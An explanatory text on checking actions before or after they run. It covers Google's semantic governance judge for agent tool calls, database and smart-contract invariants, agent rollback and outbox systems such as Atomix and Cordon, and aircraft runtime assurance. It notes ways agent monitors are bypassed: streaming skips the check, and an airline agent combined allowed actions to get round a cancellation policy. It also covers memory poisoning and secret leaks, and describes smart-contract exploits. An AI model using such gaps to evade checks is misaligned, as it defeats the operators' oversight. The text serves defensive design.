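Commercial agents often offer a model reviewer as the only alternative to constant permission prompts, and *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that users may have little or no control over it. Google's semantic governance policies, in preview in November 2026, give most of that control to the company that deploys the agent. That company's staff write rules in plain English, and a language model applies them to each tool call the agent's model proposes.

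Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes two checks on an agent's tool calls. A call must match what the user requested, so an agent asked to summarise a calendar may not send an email, and it must comply with the company's rules. A gateway between the agent and its model intercepts the model's response. If a call fails either check, the gateway replaces it with a refusal and a reason before the response reaches the agent.

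Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* reports Google's example of a finance team's agent. The team's rule allows unreleased results to go only to the company's own addresses, so the agent may email them to the company's controller but not to an outside investor, whatever reason the investor gives. An exact rule could restrict the addresses, but it couldn't easily detect unreleased results paraphrased in an email.

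A language model may give different verdicts when asked the same question twice. Google advises customers to run the checks without enforcing them at first and to review the results. The inconsistency matters most for rules that don't need a model. One of Google's examples limits refunds to 80 dollars, which a line of ordinary code can enforce with the same result every time.

The judge also decides from the conversation, the agent's instructions and the company's rules. If a rule depends on the date of an earnings release, somebody has to put that date in the agent's instructions. To check the shop's daily refund limit, the judge would have only the total the agent last looked up in the ledger, or no total if the agent hadn't looked.

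Many agents stream their model's responses, receiving the text piece by piece as the model produces it. The policy engine does not evaluate streamed responses, and Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* says the agent must call its model without streaming. If a developer later turns streaming on to make the agent feel faster, its tool calls will bypass the check.

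## Databases, smart contracts and agents that check afterwards and undo

Claude Code's classifier has to judge a command from its text, before anyone knows what the command will do. When a system can run an action provisionally, a monitor can instead check the result and cancel the action if the result breaks a rule. Databases have worked this way for decades.

### A transfer that breaks the rule halfway

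A database groups related changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. Other users normally can't see the changes until the transaction commits, which makes them permanent. The manual page *SET CONSTRAINTS* for PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, describes two times when the database can check a rule. It checks an immediate constraint after each statement (a single command, such as "subtract 100 from account A") and a deferred constraint only when the transaction commits.

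Suppose accounts A and B hold 300 and 200 dollars, and a rule requires transfers to leave the accounts' total at 500. Moving 100 dollars from A to B takes two statements.

| Point in the transaction | A | B | Total | Immediate check | Deferred check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| after subtracting 100 from A | 200 | 200 | 400 | block | none yet |
| after adding 100 to B | 200 | 300 | 500 | never gets this far | none yet |
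| at the commit | 200 | 300 | 500 | never gets this far | allow |

The immediate check blocks a correct transfer. Adding to B first doesn't help, because the total would then be 600 halfway through. The deferred check allows the transfer. If a bug leaves out the second statement, the check finds a total of 400 and the database undoes the first statement.

The rule is about transfers, so the check must cover a whole transfer. Checking smaller units can also miss violations, as when the airline agent got round the cancellation policy by combining an upgrade and a cancellation, each allowed by the rules. A deferred check is still an at-action check, because nothing takes effect before the commit.

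The check-to-use gap can remain even when the check is deferred. Suppose the two accounts, now at 200 and 300 dollars, must together hold at least 300. Two people each withdraw 200 dollars at the same moment, one from each account. Each transaction's check counts only its own withdrawal and passes with 300 dollars left, so both commit and leave 100. At its strictest setting, PostgreSQL detects this kind of conflict and cancels one of the withdrawals, which the program then has to retry.

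### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Many smart contracts hold and lend digital money. One transaction can call several contracts in turn, and programmers can put a test at any point, such as "the caller owns at least this amount". If the test fails, the blockchain can cancel everything the transaction has done so far. The caller still pays a fee for the computing.

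Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, describe an attack from April 2018 that one more test would have stopped. A digital currency called BeautyChain had a function that paid the same amount to several people. It multiplied the amount by the number of recipients and tested whether the sender owned that much. The attacker named two recipients and an amount of 2<sup>255</sup> each. The product, 2<sup>256</sup>, is one more than the largest number the contract could store, so it wrapped round to zero. The attacker owned no tokens but passed a test for zero, and each recipient got 2<sup>255</sup>. For an amount *v* and *n* recipients, the missing test is

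$$v \le \frac{2^{256} - 1}{n}.$$

Cancelling a transaction leaves nothing to clean up on the blockchain, but effects outside it may remain. If one contract calls another and a test in the second fails, the first can handle the failure and continue, and then only the call to the second is cancelled. Once a transaction has gone through, no later test can reverse it.

### Would run-time tests have stopped real attacks?

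In *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried 23 kinds of test on 42 contracts that had lost a total of over 2 billion dollars in 27 attacks between 2020 and 2022. They took the kinds of test from security audits, earlier research and existing contracts. Their tool, Trace2Inv, set the limits for each contract's tests using 70 percent of its past transactions, and the researchers counted what the tests would have blocked among the rest.

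One of the attacks was on Harvest Finance, a service that invests deposits of digital dollars and took its prices from an exchange called Curve. In a single transaction, the attacker borrowed a large sum, used it to push up a price on Curve, and deposited 49.98 million digital dollars with Harvest. Because of the false price, Harvest credited the attacker with too large a share of its fund. The attacker then brought the price back down and withdrew 50.30 million. The attacker went through this cycle three times within the transaction.

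Seventeen of the 27 attacks used flash loans, which the borrower has to repay within the same transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, so the lender risks nothing. This all-or-nothing rule protects contracts, but it also lets attackers borrow millions with no money of their own.

| What the guard blocks | Attacks blocked, of 27 | Harmless transactions blocked |
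| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. calls that arrive with an unusually large computing budget | 18 | 2.4% |
| 2. unusually high values in the calculation of a payment | 18 | 1.6% |
| 3. calls from another contract instead of directly from a user | 15 | 0.2% |
| guard 2, guard 3 or unusually heavy computing | 23 | 3.99% |
| guard 3, or guard 2 together with paying in and out in the same block | 20 | 0.28% |

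The guard on the computing budget ties for the most attacks blocked, but in 17 of its 18 cases the attacker could have got past it by sending a smaller budget. Chen and colleagues judged that an informed attacker could have adapted to the last combination in only 2 of the 20 cases. Honest users can often get past a limit on amounts by splitting a large transaction into smaller ones, but splitting doesn't help an attacker who needs one huge deposit to distort a price.

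These figures probably overstate how well the guards work, because the researchers picked the two combinations by trying many on the same 27 attacks. Both combinations also rely on checking that a user is calling the contract directly, and the researchers expected an upgrade to Ethereum, the blockchain involved, to let attackers bypass that check completely.

The guards raised computing fees by at most 0.68 percent on the four contracts tested, assuming a cheaper form of storage that programming tools did not yet fully support. Without that storage, the increase reached 4.09 percent. A later guard, described in *Enforcing Control Flow Integrity on DeFi Smart Contracts* (2025), raised fees by 3.53 percent on average.

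Bobadilla and colleagues wrote a test by hand for each of 28 attacks, and the tests blocked all 28. This follows from the study's design, because they knew each attack in advance and left out 25 others for which they could not find a suitable test. They also replayed 108,637 earlier transactions with the new tests, and 98.3 percent came out the same, but two busy contracts supplied 93 percent of the replayed transactions. At the investment service Yearn, the new test changed the outcome of 88 of 93 transactions, all from a legitimate program that did routine work on the fund. Three automatic tools together found only 2 of the 28 tests. Cancelling a bad transaction is easy on a blockchain, but somebody has to think of the right test before the attack.

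### Running first and judging the result

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar approach for language-model agents in *GoEX*. Their system runs the agent's action first, then lets the user keep or undo it. They argue that people find it hard to judge code by reading it and much easier to judge what it did, but accept that checking the process may be better in some cases, such as an audit report.

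GoEX has two ways to undo an agent's action. Suppose an agent deletes a customer from a database. With reversal, a language model writes a second command that puts the customer back. With versioning, GoEX leaves the database transaction open until the user decides whether to keep the deletion, and then commits or cancels it. Versioning is reliable, but other users may have to wait for the decision. Reversal avoids that wait, but the model may write the wrong command, so GoEX first tries the action and its reversal on a small test database. The model also generates that database, so the test may miss a case in which the reversal fails.

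For actions that nobody can undo, GoEX limits the possible damage by giving the agent only the passwords it needs. If the user asks it to send a Slack message, the agent gets the password for Slack but not for the user's bank. GoEX chooses the passwords by searching the request for service names, which is crude because a request can mention a service without permitting its use. The paper describes the design but gives no measurements of how often undo works.

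*Shall We Approve?* (2026) applies the idea to approval prompts. Its system, CAPER, runs each of a coding agent's commands in a container, a closed-off environment, and records which files and programs the command touches. The approver sees these effects before deciding. For "python3 setup.py", an approver would see what the script changed. If the approver agrees, the container keeps its new state, so the command runs only once. Otherwise, CAPER restores the state from before the command.

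CAPER switches off outgoing network access, because restoring the container would not bring back data that had left it. It still records each attempt to connect, including the destination and the files the program had read beforehand. A command that needs the network will fail, so the approver can't see what it would have done.

### Restoring an agent's earlier state

Some systems restore the earlier state automatically. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a system that treats each tool call as a transaction on the agent's files. If the call fails, the system returns the files to their state before the call. This prevents half-finished changes, but it doesn't undo a command that deletes the wrong folder without an error, because the system counts that command as a success.

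Rolling back files restores only part of a system's state. If an agent starts a server, edits its settings file and then rolls back the edit, the server may still be running with the new settings in memory. *DeltaBox* (2026) notes that agent frameworks have this problem when they reset a project with Git, a tool for tracking versions of files. Saving and restoring a whole virtual machine restores the running programs too, but by the paper's figures a restore takes 120 to 700 milliseconds.

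The agent's record of the conversation also has to match the restored files. If the framework restores only the files, the agent will act as if its edit were still in place. If the framework restores the conversation too, the agent may repeat the mistake. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both but gives the agent notes from the failed attempt.

These methods cannot undo changes in outside services. *ACRFence* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send Bob $500. The framework returns the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent sends the money again because it has no record of having paid. Banks can refuse duplicates by comparing reference numbers, but the language model makes up a new number the second time, so the bank treats the payment as new. If ordinary code had created the number and stored it outside the checkpoint, the bank could have recognised the duplicate.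 The paper lists problems of this general kind in 12 agent frameworks.

### Effects that nobody can undo

An agent can delete a Slack message, but anyone who has already read it still knows what it said. If a password leaks, its owner can make it useless by changing it, but a patient whose medical record leaks has no such remedy. The 500 dollars may come back if Bob agrees and hasn't spent the money. A broker whose post-trade controls find an unwanted purchase usually has to sell the shares to somebody else, at whatever price it can get.

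Some actions become reversible if the system prepares for them. GoEX suggests saving a copy of an email before deleting it. A shop can mark a customer's account as closed and wait a month before erasing it. These measures work because the system still controls what it may need to restore, whereas it loses control of an email once somebody else has received it.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously and keep long-term memories, calls rollback the rarest capability among the systems it covers, and undoing external effects rarer still. It also points out that an agent has to record, at the time it acts, which memory led to which action. Without that record, an agent that later learns an attacker planted a false bank account number in its memory has no way to find all the payments that used it.

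### Holding outgoing effects

A middle option between blocking an action and undoing it is to do the reversible work at once and hold back anything that leaves the system until a check passes. Edit automata do this in theory when they delay an action. Chen, Dong and colleagues built such a system for agents in *Cordon* (2026).

An agent investigating why a website is down might read logs that contain a secret access key, summarise them, and write a Slack message to the engineers on duty. Both reading the logs and telling the engineers are necessary, and the problem appears only if the key, or something derived from it, ends up in the message. Cordon makes the agent's file changes in a separate copy and holds the message in an outbox. It also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each new one. At the end, it checks the whole chain from the logs to the message against the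 user's current request, the agent's authority and the company's policy. If the check passes, Cordon applies the changes and sends the message. Otherwise, it discards both.

In 45 test tasks designed to go wrong in this way, an unprotected agent committed a violation every time. Cordon stopped all 45, while the researchers' imitations of existing defences stopped 14. Cordon's developers designed the tasks, and the result depends on Cordon recording every link in the chain. If the agent passes the key through a program Cordon doesn't follow, the message may look harmless.

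Holding a message delays it. With Cordon, the engineers on duty may not learn about the outage until the agent has finished investigating. Approvals can also expire and facts can change while an effect waits, so the check has to happen when the effect is released, as in commit-time authorization.

### Atomix and compensating actions

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines holding some actions back with undoing others. In its example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the three bookings immediately, because the agent needs real confirmations and the bookings can be cancelled later. It holds the email and tells the agent that it is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings in reverse order and discards the email.

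Such a cancellation is a compensating action, a new action meant to make up for an earlier one. It can leave something behind, such as the hotel's cancellation fee. It can also fail, for example because the hotel's website is down, and then somebody has to sort out the booking by hand. Atomix reports such cases to its operator as unresolved.

Holding has a similar problem when a transaction contains two effects that nobody can undo. Suppose a shop's agent has to order a refund by bank transfer and email the customer that it is on its way. Atomix can hold both, but it has to release them one after the other. If the email goes out and the transfer then fails permanently, the customer has received a false message. Only the email and bank services could prevent this, by agreeing to act together, and ordinary email doesn't support that.

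Mohammadi and colleagues tested each method on 500 emails that should never go out, for instance because a tool had failed or the agent had chosen another plan.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, of 500 |
| --- | --- |
| no protection | 500 |
| compensation afterwards | 400 |
| return to a checkpoint and retry | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email in the wrong category | 300 |

Every method also sent all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix did not get its zero by blocking everything. Two older methods that hold the email also scored zero, but needed more code for each tool. A developer has to tell Atomix which tools have effects that nobody can undo. If the developer gets this wrong, Atomix sends the email at once, as the last row shows.

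The researchers also made tool calls fail at random while GPT-4.1 worked on the shop tasks of τ-bench. Some calls failed before the tool acted. In others, the tool acted but its reply was lost, so a simple retry would repeat the action. With a fault rate of 30 percent, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, and returning to a checkpoint completed 16. The other methods completed at most 7 percent. Checkpoints did about as well as Atomix at finishing tasks, but much worse at keeping emails from being sent.

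### When others have read the provisional state

While Atomix waits for the flight booking to succeed or fail, the hotel room is already booked. If it was the last room, the hotel may turn another guest away. Cancelling the booking frees the room but doesn't bring that guest back. A database avoids this problem by hiding unfinished changes, but a booking on a hotel's website takes effect immediately.

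Atomix can protect agents that all work through it. It numbers transactions in order. For each resource *r*, such as a hotel booking, it keeps a frontier, and a frontier of 8 means that every transaction numbered below 8 that touches the booking has finished. If transaction *T* has number *e*(*T*) and reads or changes the resources *R*(*T*), it may commit only if

$$\text{frontier}(r) \ge e(T) \quad \text{for every } r \in R(T).$$

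Suppose transaction 7 is changing the dates of a booking when an agent reads the old dates in transaction 8 and plans a taxi. Transaction 8 has to wait for transaction 7 to finish. If the dates then change, Atomix cancels transaction 8 and the agent plans the taxi again. In 100 simulated runs with four agents working on the same order, Atomix allowed no conflicting changes. Locking the order only during each tool call allowed about five conflicting changes per run, because another agent could change the order while the first was planning. Locking it for the whole task also prevented conflicts, but made agents wait.

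Undo itself can cause conflicts. If one agent edits a file and a second agent then improves the same file, restoring the version from before the first edit also deletes the second agent's work. *ACRFence* lists reports that undo in the Cursor code editor reverted the work of unrelated agents.

### Blocking compared with undoing

Checking afterwards is most useful when the result is easy to judge and easy to reverse. Suppose an agent renames 1,000 files a day and gets 1 percent wrong. Approving a name in advance takes a person 10 seconds, because they have to open the file, while spotting a wrong name in the finished folder takes 3 seconds and fixing it takes 2 minutes. Write *a* for the time to judge an action beforehand, *b* for the time to judge its result, *p* for the share of mistakes, *u* for the time to undo one, and *h* for any lasting harm from a mistake, measured in the same units.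 If both reviews catch every mistake, running first costs less when

$$b + p\,(u + h) < a.$$

If a mistake does no lasting harm, the left side is 3 + 0.01 × 120, or 4.2 seconds per file, against 10 for approval. The advantage disappears once a mistake does lasting harm worth more than 580 seconds, or about ten minutes, of the reviewer's time. A misnamed holiday photo does far less harm than that, but a contract sent to the wrong client could easily do more.

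The same calculation can lead to different methods for different actions within one task. A coding agent can edit files freely and let its user review the changes at the end, while its emails wait in an outbox. If it has to delete a live database, a check should block the command until somebody has confirmed that a working backup exists.

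## Aircraft that take over at the last safe moment

A monitor that keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground has to be able to fly it, because blocking the pilot's next command does not stop an aircraft that is already diving. The F-16 fighter has had such a monitor, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) on an F-16 saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. He passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. He could not respond to the cockpit's pull-up warning or to his instructor shouting over the radio. Auto GCAS then rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet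 above the ground.

### From prediction to takeover

The system repeats a short cycle throughout the flight:

1. It takes the aircraft's position from GPS and looks up the ground ahead in a stored terrain map, as AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, describes.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The recovery is always a roll to wings level and a 5g pull-up.
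3. It compares that path with the height of the ground plus a safety margin.
4. If the path would enter the margin, the system takes over and flies the recovery. Otherwise it leaves the pilot alone.
5. After a takeover, it returns control once the aircraft is on course to clear the ground.

The prediction in step 2 starts from the recovery because pilots often point a fighter at the ground on purpose. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system's first save was pulling a pilot out of a steep strafing attack. The attack required a dive, so a monitor that reacted to every path ending in the ground would have made it impossible.

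Step 5 needs its own condition because a monitor that returned control as soon as the warning cleared might do so early in the pull-up, with the nose still pointing down, and then have to take over again. Auto GCAS keeps control until the course is clear, although the pilot can interrupt it at any time.

### The height a pull-up needs

A pull-up at constant speed roughly follows part of a circle. In a 5g pull-up the lift is five times the aircraft's weight. One part offsets gravity and the other four bend the path upward. For a speed *V*, a lift of *n* times the weight, and gravity *g*, the radius of the circle is about

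$$R = \frac{V^2}{g\,(n-1)}.$$

An aircraft that enters the circle in a dive at angle θ is still above the lowest point by

$$R\,(1 - \cos\theta),$$

which is the height it will lose. At 250 metres a second and 5g, *R* is about 1,593 metres, so a 30-degree dive needs about 213 metres. Each second of delay before the pull-up adds 250 × sin 30°, or 125 metres.

| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Added by one second of delay |
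| --- | --- | --- |
| 10° | 24 m | 43 m |
| 30° | 213 m | 125 m |
| 60° | 796 m | 217 m |

A fixed minimum altitude would therefore work badly. A limit of 213 metres is far too low for the steepest dive in the table, and it would interrupt a pilot who is deliberately flying low in a shallow dive. The aircraft also needs more altitude than these figures show, because it has to roll level and build up the pull first. If that takes two seconds, the 30-degree dive needs about 463 metres.

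The rule is "do not hit the ground". At 200 metres in the 30-degree dive, the aircraft has not broken the rule, but a 5g pull-up can no longer prevent a crash. The monitor for anything with momentum has to step in while the rule is still satisfied and there is still time to prevent a violation, as with the valve on the water tank.

This example ignores the roll and the safety margin. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the aircraft drops 12.5 metres between checks in the 30-degree dive. At 230 metres, continuing until the next check would leave 217.5 metres, which is enough for the pull-up, so the monitor waits. At 217.5 metres, continuing would leave 205 metres, which is too little, so the monitor takes over with about 4 metres to spare.

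### Why it acts later than a pilot would

Hobbs and colleagues list three main requirements for Auto GCAS, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. To do no harm, the system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when equipment it depends on has failed. To avoid interfering with the pilot, it must not start one during a landing. The pilot can also turn it off or choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying.

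Preventing collisions is put last because a false pull-up can do more than interrupt the pilot; it can lead pilots to switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably be enough. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of the F-16's fatal crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground. If one pilot in ten switched it off, the figure would fall to about 88 percent.

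In 1995, researchers studied how late the system should act by having pilots dive at the ground from various angles and speeds and start a hard recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The researchers measured how much time was left before a recovery would be too late to clear the ground, and set the threshold at 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time left does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

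In the simplified 30-degree dive, the aircraft loses about 188 metres of height in 1.5 seconds. The system should therefore start its pull-up between 401 and 213 metres above the ground, and every error in its data has to fit within that range. If the terrain map shows the ground 50 metres too low, the error uses up 0.4 of the 1.5 seconds.

### Tests and saves

In 1998, an American and Swedish team tested an early version of Auto GCAS on a modified F-16, flying more than 350 manoeuvres in 29 flights. They dived at the ground and at mountainsides, and looked for cases where the system might interfere with normal missions. The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months.

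AFRL credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since then. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s to the 12 F-16s. These counts leave out crashes the system failed to prevent and unnecessary pull-ups, so they can't be used to calculate either error rate.

### The Simplex architecture

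Auto GCAS supervises a human pilot, but engineers can use the same arrangement for a controller they don't fully trust, such as a neural network. They call the general method run-time assurance. In its classic form, the Simplex architecture, a primary controller runs the system until a monitor detects danger and switches control to a simple backup controller that engineers have verified.

Write *S* for the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe, *x* for the current state, and *F*(*x*, *u*) for the state one step after action *u*. The monitor allows *u* only if

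$$F(x, u) \in S.$$

Otherwise the backup acts, and its recovery also stays within *S*. A shield applies the same kind of test, using a set computed in advance. Auto GCAS instead tests one state at a time by simulating the recovery from it. That takes much less computing for a complicated aircraft, and a change in the terrain requires only a new map. But longer predictions are more sensitive to errors in the data and the model.

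The choice of backup also affects how early the monitor intervenes. In a narrow valley, a climbing turn might clear a mountain that a straight pull-up would hit. A monitor that can use only the pull-up has to take over sooner than one that can use both. Hobbs and colleagues report that a related system for avoiding other aircraft checks nine manoeuvres. A common approach is to wait until only one manoeuvre would still work, then fly it just before it is too late. Pilots already knew the F-16's single manoeuvre from training, which helped them trust the system.

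Simplex makes Anderson's third requirement easier to meet, because engineers only have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup. They can replace the primary controller without repeating that work. This is useful when the primary controller is a neural network, which is usually too complex to verify. But the extra parts can fail or be attacked, so Hobbs and colleagues advise against Simplex where a simple controller would work.

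ASTM F3269, a standard for run-time assurance on unmanned aircraft, is based on Simplex, and its second version also allows other designs. The standard covers aircraft with several backups, for example to avoid the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. These backups can conflict. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and enter a no-fly zone, a system that deals with the most urgent danger first may pull up into the zone. A single combined system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs much more and takes longer to build.

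### Blending control, and learned controllers

A sudden switch to the backup can interrupt a manoeuvre that needed only a small correction. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a gradual alternative on a modified F-16. The system mixes the pilot's command with the backup's, using a weight λ between 0 (full pilot control) and 1 (full backup control). The weight rises as the aircraft nears the edge of the safe region. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the system kept the aircraft within limits on g-force, altitude and area, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

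Singletary and colleagues also intend the system for AI pilots, but a human flew all these tests. The deliberate violations are still useful evidence for AI pilots because the monitor doesn't depend on who gives a command. However, software can change its commands faster than a human pilot can. The researchers cite earlier work that used run-time assurance on a learned controller, a neural network for taxiing an aircraft.

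*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies the idea to a vehicle's whole task. Its monitor checks whether a high-level command would still let the vehicle reach its checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and keep within its remaining budget. A detour can avoid collisions and still use so much of the budget that the vehicle can't finish.

### Qantas Flight 72

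All these monitors need accurate data about the vehicle. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its flight-control computers suddenly pitched the nose down. The aircraft dropped 650 feet, and almost everyone without a seat belt hit the ceiling. Less than three minutes later, the computers pitched the nose down again, less severely. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), states that at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

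The computers were acting to prevent a stall, in which a wing loses much of its lift because it meets the air at too steep an angle. They lower the nose when the measured angle, called the angle of attack, gets too high. The aircraft was flying normally, with an angle of attack of about 2 degrees, but one of its three units that supply air and motion data had begun to send brief false values, or spikes.

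The computers had a defence against spikes. They normally used the average of the angles from units 1 and 2. If either angle strayed too far from the middle of the three units' readings, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If a reading stayed wrong for more than one second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. But when the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted the next average without comparing the readings again. In simulations that the ATSB describes, two spikes from unit 1 got through this defence.

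| Seconds since the first spike | Unit 1 | Angle the computers used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| before | normal | 2.3° |
| 0 | first spike, shorter than one second | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 | second spike, 50.6° | 26°, the average of 50.6° and 2.3° |
| about 1.6 | back to normal | falling gradually from 26° |

In the last row, a second safeguard made things worse. The computers limited how fast the angle could change, to reduce the effect of a sudden false reading. But they did not apply this limit to the first value after the 1.2 seconds, so the false angle took effect at once, and the limit then made it fade slowly. Two protections against high angles responded together and moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose, by 10 degrees. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

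Using the middle of the three readings would have excluded the reading from a single faulty unit. The designers had avoided this method for the angle of attack because sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the aircraft. If the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both can be wrong in the same way, which makes the middle reading wrong even though the left sensor is correct.

Backup computers did not help either. After the first pitch-down, the computer in charge detected a mismatch between its two internal channels and handed over to others. They received the same false data and processed it the same way, so a different computer caused the second pitch-down.

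### What Airbus changed

Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off any unit that showed this kind of fault. It then rewrote the software, removing the 1.2-second memory and adding checks that the three angles agree and that none is changing erratically. Qantas had the first version of the new software on all its A330s by November 2009, according to the ATSB.

Reviews, simulations and a formal safety assessment had missed the flaw because nobody had fully considered what frequent spikes from one unit could do. The ATSB knew of no other case in 28 million flight hours, and the certification rules allowed failures of this severity up to about once in 10 million hours. But one event is weak evidence about a rate, and the true rate could plausibly have been as high as once in 5 million hours.

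### Harm from the monitor itself

A monitor that can take control needs stronger evidence before it acts than one that can only refuse a request, because its mistakes can do more harm. If the refund monitor has the wrong total and wrongly blocks a refund, a customer is left waiting for money. The A330's computers acted on a wrong angle and injured people on an aircraft that would have been safe if the computers had done nothing.

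Auto GCAS deals with this partly by not intervening when its equipment fails. In the terms used for the refund shop, it fails open, so the pilot keeps control but loses the protection. This only works if the system detects the failure. The faulty Qantas unit labelled its false angles as valid, so a rule against using data marked as faulty would not have blocked them.

An override lets people stop a monitor that intervenes wrongly, but the first pitch-down was over before the pilots could have worked out what was happening. In the F-16, the pilot may be unconscious and unable to use the override.

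A system can filter out brief errors by acting only when a danger persists. Below 500 feet, the A330's main stall protection acted only after the angle had been too high for two seconds. Since the computers rejected a unit that was wrong for more than one second, spikes like these could not have triggered it there. The same delay at cruising altitude would probably have prevented that protection's part in the accident, but it would also have slowed the response to a real stall. Auto GCAS has little time to wait, because the aircraft loses 250 metres of altitude in two seconds of the 30-degree dive, more than in the whole pull-up. It has to detect faults in its data before the aircraft gets that low.
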